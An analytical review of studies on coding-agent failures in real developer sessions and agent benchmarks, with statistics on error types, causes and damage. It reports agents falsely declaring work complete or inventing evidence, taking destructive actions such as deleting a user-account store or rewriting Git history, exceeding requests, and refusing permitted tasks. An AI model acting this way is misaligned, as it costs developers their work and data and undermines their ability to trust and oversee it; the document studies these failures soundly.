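The sessions came from two tools that save developers' conversations with agents. SpecStory exports conversations as text files, and developers had put 14,789 of these sessions in public GitHub repositories. The other 5,785 came from an early release of a collection that *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes. That collection uses logs from Entire, a tool that links each session to the code it produced. About 12,200 of the sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor and about 8,300 on the command line, mostly in Claude Code. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026.

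GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded an episode wherever a developer's correction or complaint showed that the agent had departed from what the developer said or meant. This first pass produced 29,896 episodes, many of them mistaken. In some, the model flagged something the developer had accepted. In others, it reported that the agent hadn't done the work, when the log just didn't include the agent's actions. A second pass checked each episode against the quoted evidence and rejected 46%.

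Two experts read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled every episode's symptom, cause, damage and resolution. Two researchers also labelled 100 episodes, and the model matched their agreed answer 84% of the time for symptoms, 72% for causes and 64% for the severity of the damage.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint | 38.33% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
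| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Reported its work inaccurately | 22.58% | Declared a feature complete although a database column was missing |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Added a test that expected the year 1961 where the program correctly gives 1936 |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Blamed build errors on outdated settings and said the faulty files didn't exist |
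| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changed the shape of a presentation's slides in answer to a question about them |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | Joined two commands with `&&` in a version of PowerShell that doesn't accept it |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes have more than one label.

Faulty code was the symptom most often linked to damage to the code itself. A quarter of faulty-code episodes caused some damage, such as a broken build. When agents misdiagnosed a project, the most common cause was acting before they had checked its current state. Malformed commands were the easiest mistakes for an agent to catch, because the shell usually returns an error. Where the log showed a resolution, agents had fixed about a fifth of these mistakes without a complaint, compared with 3% for all symptoms together.

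### Broken constraints

Many of the broken constraints were about how the agent should work. Agents asked for confirmation after developers had told them not to, ignored an existing to-do list, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required. Some kept doing so after several complaints. Other agents broke limits on the solution itself. For instance, when the developer wanted as little code as possible, they added checks for data the program had already validated.

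In about 5% of these episodes, the agent apparently followed a default behavior instead of the instruction. One kind of agent refused to use a model the developer had named, because its own knowledge was out of date. Another declined to take a screenshot even though it had a tool for that.

The most serious published example involved Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from written descriptions. A developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent's change to the description replaced the whole store of user accounts, and the developer said this had destroyed the existing users' data. After the developer complained angrily, the agent proposed a change that would have deleted the store again.

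This example doesn't quite fit its category, which is meant for instructions the developer stated literally. Tang and colleagues say the agent should have inferred the rule against deleting the accounts once the data loss was visible. The distinction between a broken constraint and a misread intention is therefore less clear than the separate percentages suggest.

Agents also break written rules when nobody complains. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 instructions from files such as AGENTS.md with agents' actual commits and found an average compliance of 59.8%. For most instructions, agents either always complied or never did. Occasional lapses would spread violations more evenly across instructions, so many violations probably depend on the particular instruction. Some of the rules that agents always followed may describe what they would have done anyway.

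Agents can also become less likely to follow instructions as a session goes on. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* found, in its experiment on how instruction files are structured, that the odds of obeying a rule fell by about 5.6% on average with each further function the agent wrote. The decline wasn't steady, and the researchers noticed it only while analysing their results. After breaking the rule once, agents still followed it 55% of the time, so they hadn't simply forgotten it.

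### Misread intent and doing too much

In 44% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's intent, the developer had left something important out of the request and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess. One developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, and called this pagination. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need to do so manually. The code may have worked perfectly, and a test written by the same agent would probably have passed.

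Asking a question before starting would have taken much less work than rebuilding the page. But Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. The two studies cover different sets of users, and neither shows whether the agent asked at the right moments.

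Overreach often begins with a misreading, and 39% of overreach episodes were also labeled as misread intent. Agents commonly treat a question as permission to change something. One developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was "showing landscape". The agent took this as a complaint and changed the slides to a narrower format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in wide landscape. In other cases the agent did the requested job but also added infrastructure that nobody had asked for. Developers took over the work themselves in 13% of resolved overreach episodes, a higher share than for any other symptom. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining to an agent what to take back.

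### False reports of success

One developer asked an agent to recheck every item in a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documents and the code, run checks, and found all ten items complete. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

In most of the false reports, the agent treats partial or unchecked work as finished. In some failed Terminal-Bench runs, the agent instead invented evidence, though a user who reads only the final message can't easily distinguish the two. In 28% of the episodes, the agent had also broken a constraint, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when the required file was missing.

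*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn. In 69.3%, the agent had overstated its success. In others, it had misreported what it observed, cited the wrong evidence or given a faulty technical explanation. The researchers also compared each claim with the record of the agent's work, because an agent's admission is weak evidence by itself, as the confession at PocketOS showed.

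Estimates of how common false reports are depend heavily on what counts as one. Tang and colleagues' figures imply about 3,640 episodes, or 18 per 100 sessions, although some sessions had several. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce that found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Transluce was looking for misaligned behaviour, whereas a developer may object to any false claim, including an honest mistake.

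### What the logs can't explain

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.49% |
| Cannot be determined | 26.85% |
| The instruction left room for interpretation | 15.36% |
| Acted before learning enough about the project | 11.11% |
| Chose to go beyond the request | 9.47% |
| Lost earlier context | 4.30% |
| Put a default habit before the instruction | 2.44% |

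Annotators chose the most common cause when an agent had disobeyed a clear instruction and they could find no more specific reason, so it largely restates the symptom. That category and the undetermined cases together make up 63% of the episodes. In these, annotators could tell from the logs what the agent did wrong but not why.

The cause was hardest to determine for faulty code (50%) and false reports (48%). An agent might falsely report that a test passed because it never ran the test, ran the wrong one, or got a misleading result from the tool. A researcher would need the full commands and outputs to tell which happened, and many logs don't include them.

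The figure for lost context may be too low for a similar reason. A conversation log preserves a developer's earlier rule even if the harness removed it from the model's context during compaction. A reader may conclude that the agent ignored an instruction the model no longer had. The human annotators agreed on only 65% of the causes, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

### Little lasting damage, but with someone watching

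In 90.50% of the episodes, the developer lost only time, effort and some trust in the agent. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, usually to the code the agent was working on. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. For example, agents finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. Five of the 11 affected something outside the developer's computer and project, such as a cloud service.

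These numbers describe supervised agents. In every episode in the study, a developer noticed the problem and objected, often before the agent had gone any further. Supervision can prevent damage like the second Terraform change, which an agent working overnight could have applied without anyone reading it.

Tang and colleagues also found a visible resolution for 1,504 episodes, and in 91.49% of them the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. They conclude that safety depends on developers' oversight. The conclusion is reasonable, but the way they chose the episodes almost guarantees a high percentage, because it normally excludes mistakes that an agent corrected before anyone complained. The figure therefore can't show how often agents catch their own mistakes. The outcome of the other 90.67% of episodes is unknown, partly because developers are more likely to report a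 failure than to confirm that something now works.

The count of 11 is uncertain because the model and the researchers agreed less on severity than on any other label. The team repeated the whole analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, but reported only that the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%, a limit almost 30 times as high as 0.07%. Some of the worst sessions may also be missing, because both tools store their logs with the project, and a developer who abandons the agent's work or loses the repository may never publish the session.

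At the reported rate of 11 episodes in 20,574 sessions, an organisation running 1,000 similar sessions a day could expect about one episode every two days, even with developers watching.

Other evidence of low risk also comes mostly from supervised work. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, and that 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. People supervise less closely as they gain experience. New Claude Code users let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that many of them are still paying attention.

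### Editors and the command line

| | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Median user messages per session | 3 | 5 |
| Episodes per user turn | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Broken constraints, share of episodes | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| False reports, share of episodes | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty code, share of episodes | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Damage beyond the code being worked on, share of damaging episodes | 16% | 41% |

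Broken constraints occur less often per turn on the command line than in editors, though they make up a much larger share of the complaints there. Multiplying the two rows gives about 2.5 broken constraints per 100 user turns on the command line and 4.3 in editors. The share is larger on the command line because developers make fewer other complaints there, especially about faulty code. However, a single turn on the command line may contain much more work by the agent, so a rate per turn favours the command line.

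Damage outside the project seems to be more common on the command line. The published percentages imply about 34 such episodes in 8,343 command-line sessions, compared with 15 in 12,231 editor sessions. Command-line agents more often deploy software, manage versions and call outside services, so their mistakes can spread further. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, and the comparison can't separate these effects from the effect of the interface. The main differences in symptoms remained when the researchers compared only SpecStory's sessions.

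### Fewer complaints, but a different mixture

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell significantly. Over the same period, broken constraints and false reports grew as a share of episodes, while the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach fell.

Broken constraints can make up a growing share of episodes even as their number falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 turns once produced 12 episodes, including three broken constraints, and now produce five, including two broken constraints. Their share would have risen from 25% to 40% while their number fell from three to two.

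Tang and colleagues suggest that training has rewarded correct code and finished tasks more than following a developer's rules or reporting honestly. That would explain the pattern, but the study doesn't test it. The growth of command-line use could also explain it, since command-line sessions came mostly late in the period and had fewer episodes per turn and larger shares of both growing symptoms. So the researchers checked the shares separately for each setting. Broken constraints grew significantly in both. False reports also rose in both, but by so little that chance could explain it. The researchers don't give separate results for the fall in the overall rate, so some of that improvement may come from the shift to the command line.

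### How often users push back, and what they keep

SWE-chat has grown since Tang's team used it, and by September 2026 it contained almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7% after it had finished. One user asked for a change to a README file, stopped the agent when it began installing software, and repeated the request word for word. Interruptions are especially common just after the agent presents a plan, before it changes any code.

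Different definitions explain much of the gap between a pushback rate of almost half and the 0.051 episodes per turn that Tang and colleagues found on the command line. Baumann and colleagues count every correction, including a developer's own change of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead". Tang's team recorded only problems that held up the work, and could combine several complaints in one episode. The model that labelled pushback for SWE-chat was also fairly crude, agreeing with people on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases. SWE-chat's pushback rate stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026.

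Users also reject code without saying so. Only 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote reached a commit. Agents rewrote some of the rest, but people deleted nearly 30% of all agent-written lines. A developer can delete a line and rewrite the same idea elsewhere, but in a check of 100 deletions, 92 had left no trace in the final code. The share of lines that reached a commit was 44.3% in the April release. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of repositories also more than tripled and the share of Claude Code sessions fell, so the two releases describe different groups of users.

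Code that users keep isn't necessarily good. When agents wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, users kept 65.0% of what the agents produced, yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote alone. Security problems that nobody notices draw no objections, so they never become episodes in Tang's study.

### Whose sessions these are

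All of these developers chose to publish their conversations. They are early users of new logging tools and work on public projects. About 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat's latest release come from the repository of the company that makes one of those tools. Agents may have different problems in a company's old, undocumented code.

Counting only voiced objections also skews the mix of symptoms. A developer in an editor can fix a small bug by hand without mentioning it, but has to say something to stop an agent from breaking the same rule again. The true share of faulty code is therefore probably higher than the recorded 17.82%. Complaints also cluster within projects. When one session had at least one episode, the project's next session had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the first session had none. The cause could be an unresolved problem, a demanding developer or a difficult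 project.

The study also can't compare models. SpecStory's exports don't record which model a developer used, and Claude models wrote 94.9% of the annotated responses in the SWE-chat part. Sending the recorded messages to another model wouldn't solve the problem, because each message responds to what the original agent did. For example, a developer's complaint about a premature commit wouldn't apply if the new model hadn't committed anything.

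In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replaced the recorded user with a simulated one that works out what the real user wanted and responds to the new agent's actions. They replayed 58 tasks with five models, and the best model depended on how the user gave instructions, such as whether the details came at the start or emerged along the way. When 16 developers read replays of their own sessions, 14 changed their ranking of the agents. The simulation is still rough. In about half of the replays in a separate test, the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested.

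## How well the four kinds sort recorded failures

Tang and colleagues classified the causes of 16,118 developer complaints, and their categories match poorly with context, tools, feedback and permissions. Other researchers have classified failures in teams of agents, in applications that people built by chatting with an agent, and in pull requests that projects didn't merge. None of these researchers designed their lists around the four kinds, so the lists are a useful test of whether the four kinds cover what people observe.

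### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

In a multi-agent system, several agents share a job. ChatDev, for example, imitates a software company by giving agents roles in design, coding and testing. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven such systems on tasks that included programming and mathematics. Six of them, running GPT-4o and Claude 3, failed between 41% and 87% of their tasks.

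The annotators began without a list of categories. They read more than 150 records of runs, labelled the problems they found, and compared and regrouped the labels until new records produced no new labels. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups. In the April 2025 version, "specification issues" make up 41.77% of the recorded failures, "inter-agent misalignment" 36.94% and "task verification" 21.30%.

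The group names can be misleading. The most common specification issue is repeating steps (17.14%), and another is disobeying the task's specification (10.98%). A clearer specification wouldn't necessarily prevent either. The misalignment group includes actions that didn't match the agent's own reasoning (13.98%), which can also happen when an agent works alone.

### Nine flaws in finished applications

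DAPLab, a lab at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications by "vibe coding", in which a person describes what they want and doesn't need to read the code. The researchers used five tools, including Cursor and Replit, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. They give an example of each pattern but no counts.

The patterns are faults in the interface, the application's temporary state (such as the contents of a shopping cart), business rules, the database, connections to outside services, security, and error handling, along with duplicated code and poor awareness of the wider codebase. Most describe what is wrong with the application, whereas MAST describes what the agents did.

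In one example, a shop takes 10% off any order over $40, but the agent's code takes 10% off each item over $40. Suppose a customer buys one item for $50 and another for $30. The total should be $72, but the code charges $75. If a test uses only the $50 item, both rules give $45 and the test passes. The agent had the rule but misread it, and a test with both items would have exposed the mistake.

The lab considers poor error handling one of the most serious patterns. In a journal application, a request for an AI summary failed, but the agent's code hid the error and left the word "Generating…" on the screen. Code like this also removes feedback that could have helped the agent fix the problem later.

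### Pull requests that projects didn't merge

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents on popular GitHub projects. The projects merged 71.48% of them. The team sampled 600 of the others and sorted the 562 that were still accessible by the main reason for rejection:

- In 228 cases (41%), no person had meaningfully engaged with the pull request before it closed.
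- In 188 (33%), the pull request was unsuitable, usually because it duplicated another one (142 cases).
- In 133 (24%), the code was at fault, and 99 of these pull requests had failed the project's automatic checks.
- In 13 (2%), the agent hadn't followed a reviewer's instructions or there was a licensing problem.

The largest group provides no evidence about the quality of the agents' work, and some of the duplicates may not have been mistakes. In the study's example, a maintainer closed pull request 706 because number 715 had replaced it. GitHub numbers pull requests in order, so the agent couldn't have found the replacement before submitting 706. The sample also includes pull requests with titles such as "testing DO NOT MERGE", which nobody expected the project to accept.

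In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) used the same collection but looked only at bug fixes. They read 326 unmerged pull requests and listed 12 reasons, while Ehsani's team found 11 patterns. The categories depend partly on who does the sorting, even when the material is closely related.

### The categories sorted by repair

The table below applies the repair test to these three lists, to the causes that Tang's team recorded, and to the root causes of the 1,184 failed terminal runs in *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). Where a row lists more than one kind, a repair of any of those kinds might have worked. "None" means that no change to the setup would clearly have helped, or that the category doesn't identify a fault to repair.

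| Study of | Category | Share | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of agents | Lost or restarted the conversation | 5.7% | Context |
| | Withheld information or ignored another agent | 1.8% | Context or none |
| | Didn't ask for clarification | 11.7% | Context |
| | Repeated steps or didn't know when to stop | 27.0% | Context or feedback |
| | Stopped too early or checked the work badly | 21.3% | Feedback |
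| | Disobeyed instructions, drifted off task or acted against its own reasoning | 32.6% | Feedback or none |
| Applications | Layout didn't match the request | No figure | Tools or feedback |
| | Wrong state, data or business rules | No figure | Context or feedback |
| | Failed connections to outside services | No figure | Context or feedback |
| | Duplicated code or lost track of the codebase | No figure | Context |
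| | Security holes | No figure | Feedback or permissions |
| | Hidden errors | No figure | Feedback |
| Pull requests | No human review | 40.6% | None |
| | Duplicate | 25.3% | Context or none |
| | Unwanted feature, wrong description or wrong branch | 5.9% | Context |
| | Failed automatic checks | 17.6% | Feedback |
| | Incorrect or incomplete code | 6.0% | Feedback or none |
| | Setup only, licensing, or ignored a reviewer | 4.6% | None |
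| Terminal runs | False premise or premature action | 34.4% | Context or feedback |
| | Neglected a requirement or ignored a signal | 19.0% | Feedback or none |
| | Misread output | 4.4% | Tools or none |
| | Knowledge gap | 24.0% | Context or none |
| | Capability limitation | 8.8% | None |
| | Environment blocker or other | 9.4% | Tools or none |
| Real sessions | Failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.5% | Feedback, permissions or none |
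| | Cannot be determined | 26.9% | None |
| | Ambiguous instruction | 15.4% | Context |
| | Acted before learning enough | 11.1% | Context or feedback |
| | Chose to go beyond the request | 9.5% | Permissions or none |
| | Lost earlier context | 4.3% | Context |
| | Put a default habit first | 2.4% | None |

These assignments are rough. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares its own list of failures with MAST and calls the mapping "many-to-one and approximate", even though both lists concern groups of agents. Each row above also covers many failures, which might have needed different repairs.

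Permissions and tools each appear in only three rows, partly because of where the data came from. The terminal runs used disposable containers, which held no customer data that an agent could delete. The pull request study includes only agents whose tools worked well enough to submit something. All these studies also count failures equally, regardless of damage, so the deletion at PocketOS would count the same as an agent asking one unnecessary question.

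The environment blockers point to a gap in the scheme. It covers agents that can do too much, but an agent may also fail because a rule or a missing credential stops it from doing its job. The fix would be to give the agent wider permissions.

### Errors with no repair, or with two

In the terminal runs, 32.8% of decisive errors were gaps in knowledge or ability. Knowledge gaps accounted for 24.0% of decisive errors, and a page of documentation in the context might have filled some of them. In the other 8.8%, the agent chose a sound strategy but carried it out badly. Within this group, only those execution errors are clearly model failures, which fall outside the four kinds.

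A knowledge gap counts as missing context only if someone could have known what to add. A team can reasonably supply the manual for its own deployment tool, but not a page on everything an agent might turn out not to know, and a very long manual creates problems of its own.

False premises cause the opposite problem, because two repairs fit equally well. In the run where GPT-5 built a website outside its Git repository, the missing fact was that the current folder was `/app`. A harness could have included the folder's name in every input, which would be a context repair, or printed it after each command that was supposed to change folders, which would be a feedback repair. Both repairs would supply the same text at different times.

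This ambiguity has a large effect on any total. If every doubtful category in the terminal runs that could be context counts as context, context accounts for

30.7 + 3.7 + 24.0 = 58.4%

of the decisive errors. If every category that could be feedback counts as feedback, feedback accounts for

30.7 + 14.9 + 4.1 + 3.7 = 53.4%.

Someone could therefore use the same 1,184 runs to argue that most failures come from missing context or that most come from missing feedback. Both statements would be true under the repair test, because a failure can have more than one repair.

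The four kinds fit failures from the real sessions worst. The largest cause of failure there, at 36.49%, was agents not following an instruction they had clearly received. The instruction was already in the context, and nothing suggests that the tools were to blame. A permission rule can enforce "don't commit without my approval" but not "write as little code as possible". A reviewer might catch violations of the second kind of instruction, but the developer was already reviewing the work in these sessions, and some agents broke the same rule again after several complaints.

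### Preventing an error without explaining it

Someone who builds harnesses can reasonably reply that these misfits should be classified by what would prevent them, since a harness can often prevent an error that the model causes. An agent with a read-only credential can't empty a production table, whether it misread the address, forgot an instruction or guessed. The developer can choose the repair without knowing which of these happened.

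On this view, the four kinds sort remedies better than they sort causes. Causes and remedies can have a many-to-many relationship. The agent at PocketOS and the agent building the website both acted on an unchecked assumption, but a narrower credential would have protected PocketOS and would not have helped the website.

An experiment by Cemri and colleagues supports the reply. They kept the same model in ChatDev, and its success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4% when they gave clearer instructions about each agent's role, and to 40.6% when they arranged the agents differently. The new arrangement cut failures by about a fifth, from 75.0% to 59.4%. The percentages would fit 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32 tasks, in which case chance could explain much of the gain.

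Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't eliminate the failures in MAST. They compare agents to people in a badly structured organisation, which can fail disastrously even when its members are highly capable. The ChatDev experiment suggests that structure matters, but it doesn't test the conjecture, which would require putting a stronger model in the unchanged system. Most of the failures remained after the changes, and they may have needed either a harness change that nobody tried or a better model.

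The reply works best when people can state the correct behaviour in advance and software can check or enforce it. For example, 99 pull requests failed automatic checks that already existed, so a harness could have run those checks before submission and returned any errors to the agent. The agent might still have been unable to fix the code, but it wouldn't have had to submit it in that state.

Columbia DAPLab wants to extend this approach to users' requirements. It argues that agents treat requirements as preferences, and that the surrounding system should extract them as policies and enforce them strictly. That could work well for a rule about approvals. In the discount example, though, if a model misread the requirement in the same way during extraction, the system would enforce the wrong price.

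Agents' own tests have a similar problem. In Park's analysis of newer models on Terminal-Bench 3.0, agents often passed the checks they wrote because they had based them on their own misunderstanding of the task. More feedback of this kind wouldn't have helped. Feedback also fails when the model doesn't use it, as in the terminal run where the agent received the same message about `sudo` four times and never questioned its diagnosis.

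The reply is weakest when the remedy would contain the answer. The best agent on the Matplotlib task edited four files when the correct fix was three lines in another part of the program. A note giving those three lines would have prevented the failure, but a person would have had to solve the problem to write it. If the repair test is read loosely enough to count such a note as missing context, every wrong answer is a context failure and the category is no use for sorting failures.

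A stricter repair test would count a change only if someone could reasonably have made it before the run, without knowing how that run would go wrong. A note that a script regenerates auth.ts every night would count, and so would a credential limited to staging, but the Matplotlib note would not. More of the knowledge gaps and broken instructions would then be classified as model failures, though people will still disagree about what a developer could reasonably have foreseen.

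### How well annotators agree

All these percentages also depend on people or models giving the same failure the same label. The studies differ considerably in how well their annotators managed this. Most report a kappa:

| Study | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Which of the failure modes occurred | Kappa 0.24 at first, 0.88 after revisions |
| Ehsani and colleagues | Main reason for rejection | Kappa 0.55 at first, 0.91 after revisions |
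| Zhao and colleagues | Root cause of the decisive error | Kappa 0.83 |
| Tang and colleagues | Cause of the complaint | 65% identical labels |

Tang's team reports plain percentages because kappa can be low when a few categories are much more common than the rest. For a rough comparison, suppose that two annotators chose causes at random in the proportions the study found. They would agree about 22% of the time, so 65% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about

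(0.65 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.55.

This is close to where Ehsani's team started. Annotators reached the highest scores in the table after discussing their disagreements and rewriting the categories. Cemri's team had three annotators label five runs in the first round and 15 in total, so its 0.88 comes from a small sample. Ehsani's team reached 0.91 on 100 pull requests. Two annotators then divided the other 500 between them, so nobody measured agreement on most of the final labels.

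The terminal study's 0.83 has a different weakness, because its annotators started from drafts by a Claude model. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) similarly gave its annotators suggestions from three models. They identified the earliest step that caused the failure from the record, without rerunning the task with that step changed. They could therefore agree perfectly and still be wrong about whether changing the step would have prevented the failure.

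Having fewer categories doesn't guarantee that annotators will agree. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to four broad categories and trained its annotators on examples, but their kappa was only 0.62 on the main category, compared with 0.81 on the type of step where the failure occurred.

People generally agree more readily on what happened, or where, than on why. Tang's annotators agreed on 92% of judgements about whether a problem had visibly been resolved, and on 79% of symptoms. The terminal study's annotators also agreed more on when errors occurred than on what caused them. The difficulty remains when a model does the labelling. When Tang's team had the model relabel 500 episodes, judging one aspect at a time, the causes it gave matched its earlier answers only 61% of the time.

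Low agreement matters for a figure such as 36.49%. With 16,118 episodes, random sampling would give it a standard error of only 0.4 points, which makes it look very precise. Labelling errors can be far larger, and collecting more episodes doesn't reduce them. If a labeller finds a share *h* of the true cases and wrongly adds a share *f* of the others, then

true share = (reported share − f) / (h − f).

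If the labeller finds 70% of the cases where an agent disobeyed a clear instruction and wrongly adds 10% of the others, the true share is 44%. If it finds 80% and wrongly adds 20%, the true share is 27%. These error rates are invented, but they are plausible for a model that matched the agreed human answer on 72% of causes. Disobeying a clear instruction was common, but the estimate isn't precise enough to justify decimal places, and this may not be the largest category.

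Even if labelers agreed closely, a percentage measured on one team's agents may not hold for another's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that teams build categories from their own agents' runs, because its author's first list left out the failures that turned out to dominate. It repeats advice to start with at least 100 runs but notes that nobody has tested that number. In a sample of 100, a category with a 30% share has a standard error of about 4.6 points, even if every label is correct. That is precise enough to choose which repair to try first. The team can then rerun the same tasks to see whether the repair works.
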